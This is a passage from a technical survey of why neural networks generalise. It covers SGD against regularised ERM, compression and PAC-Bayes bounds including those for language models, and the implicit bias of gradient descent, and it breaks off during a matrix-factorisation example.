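If every example's loss is convex, adding a penalty lets ERM match SGD's 1/√m rate. The penalised objective is R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ around 1/√m. Perhaps, then, SGD is itself a form of regularised ERM with an implicit penalty.

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, showed that SGD's success cannot in general be explained as regularised ERM. For any regulariser fixed before the data arrive, they construct a problem on which regularised ERM keeps a constant excess risk however many examples it has, while one-pass SGD still learns at the usual rate. Their problems meet a weaker condition than the one above, since the risk is convex but the losses on single examples need not be. SGD's guarantee still holds because its proof used only the convexity of the risk.

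The squared-norm penalty case illustrates the argument. Let e₁ be the vector with 1 in its first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Each example has a random string x of d bits and a sign y, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The loss is y times the length of w − e₁, counting only the coordinates where x has a 1. Averaging over y gives 0.2 times that length, so the risk is convex and lowest at e₁. When y is −1, however, the loss falls as w moves away from e₁.

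If d exceeds 2^m, there is a good chance that some coordinate is 1 in every negative example and 0 in every positive one. Moving w along that coordinate lowers the loss on about 40% of the sample and does not raise it on the rest, so ERM does this. A penalty strong enough to prevent it also pulls w away from e₁ towards zero, so regularised ERM misses the optimum whether the penalty is weak or strong, even if λ is tuned to the sample.

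The claim is meaningful only if the regulariser is independent of the sample. Otherwise one could define a penalty that is lowest at whatever an algorithm returned, and any algorithm would count as regularised ERM. The result rules out a general theory in which SGD's implicit bias is a fixed, sample-independent penalty, although such a penalty does exist for particular models, such as linear regression.

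### Low risk with a poor fit

In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) found that SGD's training error can be large while its risk is small.

In their construction, each example is a string of d bits in which 1s are very rare. The main part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the coordinates where the string has a 1. Because 1s are rare, the risk is close to zero for every allowed w. But d is exponentially large, so at every step some coordinates have had a 1 in every example so far. An extra term in the loss records these coordinates in spare weights and then pushes SGD's next step along one of them. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so no later step undoes the move.

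With steps of size 1/√m, the final weights have a loss of about 1 on the first example in the pass, about 0.7 on an example from the middle, and about 0 on a new example. They do far worse on the training data than on new data, which is the reverse of overfitting.

Most generalisation theory rests on the inequality

test error ≤ training error + |test error − training error|

and tries to make both terms on the right small. Here both are large, so no bound of this form can account for SGD's success, whether it comes from uniform convergence or from stability. As Koren and colleagues point out, SGD is not stable in this problem even in the weakest sense. That is compatible with stability as the condition for learnability, which needs only some stable learner to exist, and regularised ERM is one.

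The gap between risk and empirical risk depends on how SGD draws its examples. If it draws m examples at random from the training set with replacement, the gap shrinks as 1/√m for a suitable average of the weights.

### More than one pass

People usually train image classifiers for many passes, or epochs, over the same data. The proof of the 1/√m guarantee fails at the first repeated example, because the weights already depend on it. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) found that, with the step size that is optimal for one pass, a second pass raises the excess risk from about 1/√m to a constant in the worst case.

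The construction combines a variant of Feldman's loss with a term that SGD can follow. During the first pass, the main weights stay at zero while spare weights record the examples. The complete record determines a vector absent from every training example, and the gradients of the second pass lead directly to that vector. This cannot happen during the first pass, because the weights have no information about examples still to come. The order of the examples makes no difference. SGD that samples with replacement fails in the same way after about m·log m steps, by which time it has probably drawn all m training examples.

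From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk after T steps in total is of the order of

1/(ηT) + η√T

as long as the number of passes does not exceed m. The step size matters as much as the repetition. Their matching upper bound has one more term, ηT/m, and all three terms are about 1/√m if SGD makes m passes with η = m^(−3/2). For 10,000 examples that is 10,000 passes, with steps one ten-thousandth of the single-pass size. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens during the second pass, and whether smooth losses, which have no kinks, behave as badly.

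On other convex problems, multiple passes help. Kale and colleagues constructed one where k passes of SGD reduce the excess risk to about 1/√(mk), while a single pass cannot do better than 1/√m and regularised ERM does not learn at all. Their version of SGD holds back half of the data and uses it to choose among the averages computed after each pass. Many practitioners also hold back data for this kind of selection.

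### How much carries over to deep networks

All the failures above are existence results. SGD's one-pass guarantee holds for every problem in the setting, whereas ERM fails on problems designed to make it fail, using losses with hidden records and vectors that no training example contains. Burla and Livni grant that their theorem does not cover most convex problems. They defend the worst-case approach by arguing that SGD succeeds on every convex problem, so if the shape of the empirical risk explained that success, it should help ERM on every problem too. The counterexamples show that it does not, which refutes the idea that low empirical risk, or a typical way of achieving it, logically guarantees low risk.

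It is unclear whether image classifiers or language models work like this. Their losses are not convex in the weights, so even SGD's guarantee no longer applies. Kale and colleagues give the closest theoretical result, for a two-layer network in which each first-layer unit receives only one input. For one distribution, SGD learns this network at the 1/√m rate, while ERM fails with probability at least 0.9 if the number of inputs is at least 2^m. They acknowledge that it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks look like their constructions.

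The convex examples also differ from deep networks in how they behave. The networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised after many passes over the same images, whereas in the convex examples a second pass at full step size can ruin generalisation. Koren and colleagues also prove that with individually convex losses the risk of one-pass SGD never exceeds its empirical risk by more than about 1/√m on average, so this setting cannot reproduce a network that fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. The convex results show that SGD and ERM are different rules, but they do not explain how such a network generalises.

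### Training on fresh data

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and developers commonly train them on so much text that most of it passes through the model about once. If each batch B is a new draw from the distribution, the current weights θ were settled before B arrived, and so

E[gradient of the average loss on B] = gradient of R at θ

When each training example is used only once, SGD takes noisy gradient steps on the true risk, as in the one-pass convex proof. The loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the current model's true risk. The training curve is therefore effectively an estimate of test performance, and there is little of the gap between training and test error that the random-label experiment made so hard to explain.

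But that doesn't explain why the models are good. Without convexity, no theorem guarantees that following the gradient of the risk leads anywhere near its minimum, let alone in a feasible number of steps. The models also still need an inductive bias, because at any point in training a model has seen only a tiny part of the text it could be given, and its predictions on the rest depend on what it has learned from that part. We still need to explain why SGD on these architectures lowers the true risk so quickly.

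Training is also only approximately single-pass. Web text contains many near-duplicates, developers repeat sources they value, and later stages of training often make several passes over small datasets.

An older experiment connects the two regimes. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020), Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi compared an offline learner, which reuses a fixed training set, with an online learner that gets new examples at every step. They split the offline network's test error into two parts:

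offline test error = online test error + (offline test error − online test error)

The experiments compared offline networks, which reuse a fixed training set, with online networks, which see each image only once. Both had the same architecture and took the same number of steps. To have enough data, the experiments used millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR10, produced by a generative model. In one comparison, the offline networks went through 50,000 images 100 times, while the online networks went through 5 million images once. The two test errors stayed close until the offline networks had nearly fitted their training set, even though by then the offline networks did much better on their training images than on new ones.

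A hundred passes over the same images were thus almost as good as fresh data, the opposite of what can happen in the convex worst case. If this holds widely, explaining offline generalisation is mostly a matter of explaining how fast a network learns online. However, this is an empirical regularity from image classification, and the experiment does not show why the difference between the two learners stays small.

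### Is ERM "fundamentally confused"?

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, an advocate of singular learning theory, argued in a LessWrong post that ERM is "fundamentally confused". One of his complaints was that it starts from a loss function and hides the probability model behind it. For instance, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood under Gaussian noise. Minka had made a similar objection in *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle* (2000), that ERM is incomplete because it accounts for the loss but not for how the data arise.

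Hoogland also argued that risk discards too much information, because two classifiers that are each right half the time have the same risk even if they disagree on every input. He complained that learning theory had tied ERM to uniform convergence and to worst-case bounds too loose to be useful for neural networks.

Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replied in a comment that ERM solves a precisely stated problem, PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, in which the learner must, with high probability, come close to the best predictor in a class whatever the distribution. This may not capture real-world learning, and Pathak thought its main weakness was the requirement to succeed even on the worst distribution. Neural networks work even where PAC learning is provably impossible, so theorists need a better definition of learning. But he saw no confusion in ERM. He cited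 Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to the one of interest when discussing hidden probabilities, since a learner that only has to predict need not model the whole distribution.

Hoogland later called the post outdated and said it tried "a little too hard to be provocative". He agreed with everything in the reply, especially the remark that any confusion lies in PAC learning, which theorists are working on.

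Pathak's defence is sound for classification, where ERM is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but it does not extend to learning in general. In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner must also succeed on every distribution, and SGD does so while ERM can fail. Hoogland's two classifiers show that risk is a poor measure of how similar two functions are, but ERM does not use it to measure similarity. The part of his criticism that still stands is that the optimiser and the architecture favour some functions over others with the same empirical risk, which Pathak did not dispute.

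## The view that classical theory suffices once simplicity is measured properly

Even if PAC learning is a poor model of what neural networks do, theorists may not need new mathematics. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the necessary tools have existed for decades, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, the random-label experiment undermines only the bounds that measure the size of a whole class of functions, and older bounds that weigh functions individually still apply.

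### A soft preference in place of a small class

The textbook way to prevent overfitting is to restrict the class, for example by fitting a quadratic instead of a polynomial of high degree. Wilson recommends keeping the large class and adding what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that rules none of them out. His running example is a polynomial of very high degree, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, which training fits by minimising

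misfit to the data + Σ γʲ·wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The penalty on each term grows with its power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty uses only the constant and linear terms, however many higher terms are available. If the data are pure noise, the same model can fit them perfectly by using its higher terms. In tests on three curves of varying complexity, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size.

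So a model need not be a neural network to memorise noise and still generalise from structured data. Wilson also repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random CIFAR10 labels, using a Gaussian process, a much older method that puts a prior directly on functions. The Gaussian process fitted every training label, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, as it does for neural networks.

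Structural risk minimisation can build in a soft preference for simplicity, but people normally use it to trade some fit for smaller capacity. Wilson wants models able to fit the data exactly, noise included, with a preference for the simplest function that does so. He thinks some aspects of deep learning remain relatively distinctive and poorly explained, including networks' ability to learn useful representations and the low-loss paths that connect separately trained networks.

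### Unequal shares in the union bound

The mathematics behind this view is a small change to the proof for finite classes. That proof gave every function in H an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the union bound doesn't require equal shares. Before seeing any data, we can choose a weight P(h) for each function so that the weights sum to at most 1, and give h the share P(h)·δ.

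With the zero-one loss, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more to e^(−2mt²) for any single h. Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives each function its own margin. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. H can now be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. The bound holds for all of them at once, so it also holds for a function that someone picked after looking at the data. If h makes no training errors, the shorter argument from the finite case works with the same shares and gives

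R(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

In the seven-bit example, a soft preference for simple functions gives them a bound only about one percentage point weaker than a strict restriction to them does. With a class of only sixteen simple functions, the error bound after 64 examples was about 9%. Under the earlier prior, which covers all 2^128 functions but reserves half of the probability for those sixteen, the bound for each of them is about 10%. Any function outside the sixteen has a weight of 2^(−129), which gives a vacuous bound of 144%.

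The bound holds for any prior chosen without looking at the training examples, even if the prior isn't true or the network doesn't use it. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose.

### From Kolmogorov complexity to file size

To favour simple hypotheses, Wilson uses the prior P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h given the architecture. Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so that the sum of P(h) over all h is at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then becomes K(h)·ln 2. Since the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper bound on K(h), one can obtain a guarantee for a network trained by any method from its training error and the size of that file.

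Suppose that a network fits all 50,000 of its training examples and compresses to 10,000 bits. At 95% confidence,

R(h) ≤ 0 + √( (10,000 · 0.693 + 3.0) / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.26

The sharper formula for zero training error gives about 14%. If the network has ten million weights and we use 32 bits to describe each one, the full description is 320 million bits long. The right-hand side of the first formula is then about 47, or 4,700%, although the network and its predictions have not changed.

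The bound also gives the right result for random labels. Given the training images, a network that has memorised their labels can reproduce them, so describing the network can hardly take fewer bits than describing the labels. Random labels in ten classes take log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits each, or about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images, and at that length the first formula gives a bound of 107%. The formula therefore provides a guarantee for a network that has found a short rule but not for one that has memorised random labels. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure under which large trained networks are simple, and Wilson answers that Kolmogorov complexity is one.

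The choice of programming language matters more than he suggests. He points out that a translator between two languages takes kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data, but in the example above one extra kilobyte raises the bound from 26% to 35%. The bound is also just as valid for a code that gives short names to arbitrary functions, as with the sixteen coin-tossed tables. A code that favours simplicity does better in practice only because real data have the property that short programs fit them.

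### PAC-Bayes bounds

Often many settings of the weights do about equally well, and it doesn't matter which of them training returns. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this. They concern a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data, and compare Q with a prior P that may not. One common form is

average risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

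The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), and the result is almost the countable-hypothesis bound. Suppose instead that P is uniform over all descriptions of 10,000 bits and that 2^4,000 of them fit the data. If Q is uniform over those, the divergence is 6,000 bits rather than 10,000, because it takes fewer bits to specify a large region of good networks than a single one. The guarantee for 50,000 examples then improves from 26% to about 20%.

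In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST. As Wilson recounts, the bounds were informative for true labels but vacuous for random ones. By 2022 a bound of this kind guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that a model with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10.

A test set can show how good a network is without such a bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, adding about 1.2 percentage points to the error on 10,000 fresh test images gives a guarantee at the same confidence. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. A compression bound is interesting for what it might explain, since it uses only the fit to the training data and the length of a description.

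### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models. Wilson is one of the authors. They had to deal with three obstacles:

- The tokens in a text are not independent, so they treated whole documents as the examples.
- The usual loss is the number of bits, −log₂ p, that the model needs to encode each token, and it has no upper limit. They mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens, so that no token can cost more than log₂(V/α) bits.
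- An ordinary model's weights take far too many bits. Their method, SubLoRA, trains only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to a randomly initialised network. They then rounded and compressed the list.

They applied this to GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that they trained on a collection of web pages containing more than 9 billion tokens. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound below that is informative.

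| Training method | Guaranteed bits per token | Measured bits per token on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Among the three compressed models, those with better guarantees also predict better, but the ordinary model predicts far better than all of them and its guarantee is worthless. At 4.35 bits, its uncertainty is about that of an even choice among 20 tokens, compared with nearly 1,500 for the SubLoRA model, which often writes ungrammatical text. The bound holds for a model that nobody would use, and it doesn't explain why the ordinary model predicts well. These numbers are consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's suspicion that such modifications remove whatever makes the original network hard to bound.

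For versions with 354, 458, 773 and 849 million weights, the guarantees were 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models find more compressible solutions and are not just better at memorising. The evidence for that is thin, because the gain is at most 0.17 bits and doesn't grow steadily with size. The smallest model also has the best guarantee on how often the right token is missing from a model's top 100 guesses. However, Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger models less, so better guarantees may exist. When they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the guarantees got worse, which shows that they respond to structure in the data.

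Later work moved to models that people use. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example, which gives a far larger sample, and obtains informative bounds for models of up to 70 billion weights. Wilson cites *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) for bounds on billion-weight models that are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size and amount of training data. He stresses that neither result depends on restricting the model to a low-dimensional space, which SubLoRA does.

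Several papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* replaces the count of weights with a measure based on a dictionary of features. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights for which guessing gives 17.97 bits. With 32,000 examples, the bound for GPT-2 small is 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* covers a later stage of training, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The pretrained model exists before this stage begins, so the description need only contain the change in the weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* uses a different PAC-Bayes inequality to get tighter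 guarantees for models that evaluate outputs.

### Which description length tracks generalisation?

In the table of GPT-2 results, the best model had the longest description, so the size of a compressed file can be a poor guide to how well a model performs. An ordinarily trained network may still be simple in some way that this size doesn't reflect. The prequential code measures description length without writing down any weights.

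Suppose Alice and Bob both have the training images and the same untrained network, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label encoded using the network's current predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A predictable label therefore takes almost no bits, while a surprising one takes many. Both then train their copies on that label in the same way, and she sends the next. At the end Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network, although Alice never sent a weight. The total number of bits, L_preq, is therefore the length of a description of both the labels and the trained network.

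Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, isolate the network's share by subtracting L̂, the number of bits the final network needs for the same training labels. They call the difference the prequential regret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new data instead:

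prequential regret = L_preq − L̂

excess description length = L_preq − m · (final test loss per example)

Regret and excess description length differ on random labels because regret also counts information from the labels that doesn't help on new data. With 50,000 images in ten classes, L_preq is at least about 166,000 bits on average, because no network can predict random labels better than chance. A network that memorises them has an L̂ near zero, so its regret is at least about 166,000 bits. But its test loss is no better than 3.3 bits per image, so its excess description length is near zero, or negative if overfitting makes the network confidently wrong.

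Suppose that with true labels the same network needs 40,000 bits in total, fits every label, and has a test loss of 0.5 bits. The regret is then 40,000 bits and the excess description length is 15,000. A small regret goes with a small gap between training and test performance. Excess description length can't predict that gap, because its definition already includes the test loss. Donoway and colleagues designed it to measure how much fine-tuning adds to what a language model already knows.

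Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. Among the networks that fitted their training data well, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or error. The only other measure based solely on the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error. The pattern was similar across 99 networks on CIFAR100, except for three that had barely learned their training data.

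This is less surprising than it looks, because each term in L_preq is a loss on labels the network had not yet seen. In these experiments Alice sent the labels in up to 40 growing blocks, and the last block held about an eighth of the data. The regret divided by m is an average loss on unseen examples minus the final training loss. The gap is the final loss on unseen examples minus the same training loss. So the regret is close to a held-out estimate made from the training set. That is useful when test data are scarce, but it is weak evidence that simplicity causes the generalisation.

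They also prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, under a code that assigns short codewords to the weights this training procedure often produces. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one would assign them after seeing only its weights and the images. Nobody can check this condition directly. It fails for networks that underfit and for networks that memorise the labels, in the sense that their weights nearly identify them.

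Their further step, from regret to a guarantee on test error for deterministic training, gives a bound that rules out nothing. The argument splits m + n examples at random into m for training and n for testing, and it includes the choice of split in the description. If there are N possible splits, this divides the prior by N, so the bound can rule out only outcomes with probability below 1/N. But any outcome that can happen, including a wrong answer on every test example, happens in at least one of the N equally likely splits and so has probability at least 1/N.

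### Why would training find a compressible network?

The countable-hypothesis bound holds for any function in the class, whether it was found by SGD, exhaustive search or random guessing. It can therefore certify that a trained network generalises, but it offers only a limited explanation of why training found such a network. A class that contains a good network with a short description also contains functions that fit the same data but have no short description, and for those the bound on the error exceeds 100%. The experimenter measures the network's compressibility after training and enters it into the formula.

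Wilson argues that as a network grows, the volume of flat solutions grows exponentially and eventually far exceeds the volume of solutions that fit the data but generalise badly. A solution is flat if moderate changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Flat solutions tend to be compressible, because one can round their weights coarsely without harm. In his view, an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to miss them, so he regards the biases of SGD as helpful but unnecessary. He cites experiments in which Guess and Check generalised about as well as SGD. He adds that real data also tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, so the functions that networks are biased towards are often the right ones.

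If this is correct, it closes the gap, but it is an empirical claim about how neural networks distribute volume among functions, not a result of classical theory. It is closely related to Valle Pérez and colleagues' claim that random weights mostly compute simple functions. In Burla and Livni's convex problem, every sufficiently exact minimiser fails, so the claim can't hold for all models and must depend on something particular to networks and their data. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and Lotfi and colleagues say the mechanism is not clear.

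A small-scale experiment also shows a standard training objective leading away from short descriptions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started from small recurrent networks that already solved a task perfectly, such as predicting the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets, and continued the search with a genetic algorithm under different objectives. For the simplest bracket language, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. When the objective was the total description length of the network and the data, the search kept a network of that length. With a standard penalty on squared weights, it ended with a network of 1,140 bits, which fitted the training sample better than the true rule does but had a test loss 10.7% above the optimum.

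Gradient descent can't minimise a network's description length, because that length doesn't change smoothly with the weights. But on the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use gradient descent with the ordinary objectives, it also moved away from the perfect networks and worsened their test loss. Penalties on weight size don't measure information, since a small number such as 0.02234 can have more digits than 0.1. Minimising description length also fell short on a language with two kinds of brackets, where it shortened the network from 579 bits to 327 but left the test loss 2% above the optimum.

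These networks are tiny, and the experiment doesn't rule out the abundance of flat solutions that Wilson expects in large ones. But it shows that the usual training objectives don't reward short descriptions. If SGD reliably finds compressible networks, the preference must come from how SGD moves through weight space or how the architecture maps weights to functions.

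## The view that the optimiser selects: the implicit bias of gradient descent

When many solutions to a linear regression problem tie for the lowest loss, one can calculate exactly which of them gradient descent reaches. Many theorists hope that implicit biases of this kind explain why deep networks generalise, and they have proved a series of results that begin with linear models and get gradually closer to real networks.

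### The smallest solution that fits

A linear model predicts ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of its weights and the input. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on example i is

(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

This is a multiple of the input xᵢ. Every step therefore adds multiples of training inputs to w, and weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Suppose training ends at such a w and it fits every example. Any other interpolating solution can be written as w + v, and because both give the same outputs on the training inputs, ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for every i. So v is at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras

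‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

Gradient descent from zero has therefore found the interpolating solution with the smallest norm.

A linear model fitted to the single example x = (1, 2), y = 5 has zero empirical risk at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent starting from zero can only move along multiples of (1, 2), and it meets the line at (1, 2). The squared length of this solution is 5, compared with 25, 10 and 6.25 for the other three.

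The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (4, −2), which also predicts 0 for this input, the same procedure ends at (5, 0). In general, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point.

The choice of optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. In this example the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so the division cancels the difference and both weights move by the same amount. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its formula, Adam meets the line at (5/3, 5/3). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that momentum and random batches do not change the solution in least-squares problems.

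A small norm is not always an advantage. If the true rule is y = 5x₁, the solution (1, 2) predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0), where the right answer is 5. The smallest-norm solution puts weight on every input coordinate that could explain the data, which suits only some targets.

If a network's layers are wide enough and its initial weights have a suitable scale, training barely moves any single weight, and the network behaves almost exactly like linear regression on a fixed set of features. The architecture and initial weights determine these features, which define the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites work showing that for common architectures this kernel strongly favours simple functions. So even in this case, gradient descent contributes only the preference for a small norm, and the architecture determines which functions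 have a small norm.

Real networks also change their features during training. In a LessWrong review of papers on inductive bias, Quintin describes experiments in which the kernel shifted to match the labels, so a theory with fixed features leaves out part of what networks learn.

### Maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gets every training label right. Doubling that w doubles every u and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. The weights therefore grow without bound during training, but only their direction affects the predicted labels.

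Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. It is the solution to the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i

Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, solve this problem explicitly, whereas gradient descent solves it even though the loss has no margin term. The theorem requires a linear model, separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. Unlike the result for regression, it holds from any starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes maximum margin in classification as the counterpart of minimum norm in regression.

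This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. When u is large, an example's share of the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−u), so an example with u = 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with u = 20. These ratios grow with the weights, and eventually the updates consist almost entirely of the examples nearest the boundary. The weights therefore approach a direction built only from those examples, as the maximum-margin problem requires.

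Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The training loss falls as 1/t after t steps, but the distance to that direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs without explicit regularisation.

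| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory accounts for both. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, which raises the loss, but the direction of the weights may still be improving, which would lower the error. However, nearly all of the fall in error came before epoch 400, while the network was still fitting its last training examples. Slow growth of the margin after a perfect fit can explain only about 0.2 percentage points of the fall.

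For linear models there is also a guarantee on test error. According to *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020), if a linear classifier separates the whole distribution with margin γ, then after T steps on m examples the test error is at most about

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of weights does not appear. Once T reaches m, further steps improve the guarantee very little, so good generalisation does not have to wait for the slow convergence to the maximum margin. But the assumption that one linear rule separates every possible input is a strong one.

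### Margins in deep networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms, the constants that units normally add to their inputs, and L is then the number of layers. Doubling every weight of a five-layer network multiplies its output by 32 but changes no predicted label. To compare margins fairly, one therefore divides by the size of the weights:

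normalised margin = (smallest yᵢ·f_θ(xᵢ) over the training set) / ‖θ‖^L

Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. They also showed that every direction the weights settle towards satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f_θ(xᵢ) ≥ 1.

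A constrained optimum normally satisfies the KKT conditions. For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution satisfies them, but in a deep network, solutions with smaller margins can satisfy them too. So despite the paper's title, the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds the largest margin. The theorem also applies only after the network has fitted its training data, so it cannot explain how training reached that particular fit. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

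The margin also grows slowly in practice. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. By raising the learning rate as the loss fell, they reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10^(−800), far lower than anyone needs.

Many modern networks are not homogeneous, because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or use activation functions other than ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the margin results to a broad class of such networks. The proof requires the departure from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the output, and it applies only once the loss is small relative to that departure. It still shows only that training leads to a KKT point.

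A harder problem is that these theorems describe weights, whereas generalisation depends on the function the network computes. Soudry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in general how a preference for small weights translates into a preference among functions, and that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions. The translation is known in some special cases. For example, Cai and colleagues mention a two-layer network with a variant of ReLU that gradient flow turns into a linear classifier when the data are symmetric.

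There is also some evidence that real training does not maximise the margin. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on data with several features, each sufficient to predict the label, relied only on the simplest. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks kept using a feature that separates the classes with a single threshold even when a feature that needs several thresholds offered a wider margin. This suggests that training favours what is easy to learn first, a bias that theorems about the end of training would not capture.

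### A table with a missing entry

Matrix factorisation is the simplest model in which the order of learning affects the final function. Suppose we know three entries of a two-row table, (1, 2) and (3, ?), and want to predict the fourth.

If gradient descent adjusts the four entries directly, starting from zero, the unknown entry stays at 0 because it has no effect on the loss. Suppose instead that the table is a product W = UV of two 2×2 matrices, which is a two-layer linear network, and that gradient descent adjusts U and V. The network can still represent every table, so the class of functions and the empirical risk are unchanged, but changes to U and V that fit the known entries now also change the unknown one.

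There are at least two natural candidates for its value:

- The entry 6 makes the second row three times the first. The table then has rank one, which means that a single pattern generates both rows.
- The entry 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and measures its size. The norm is 5 with this entry and about 7.1 with 6.

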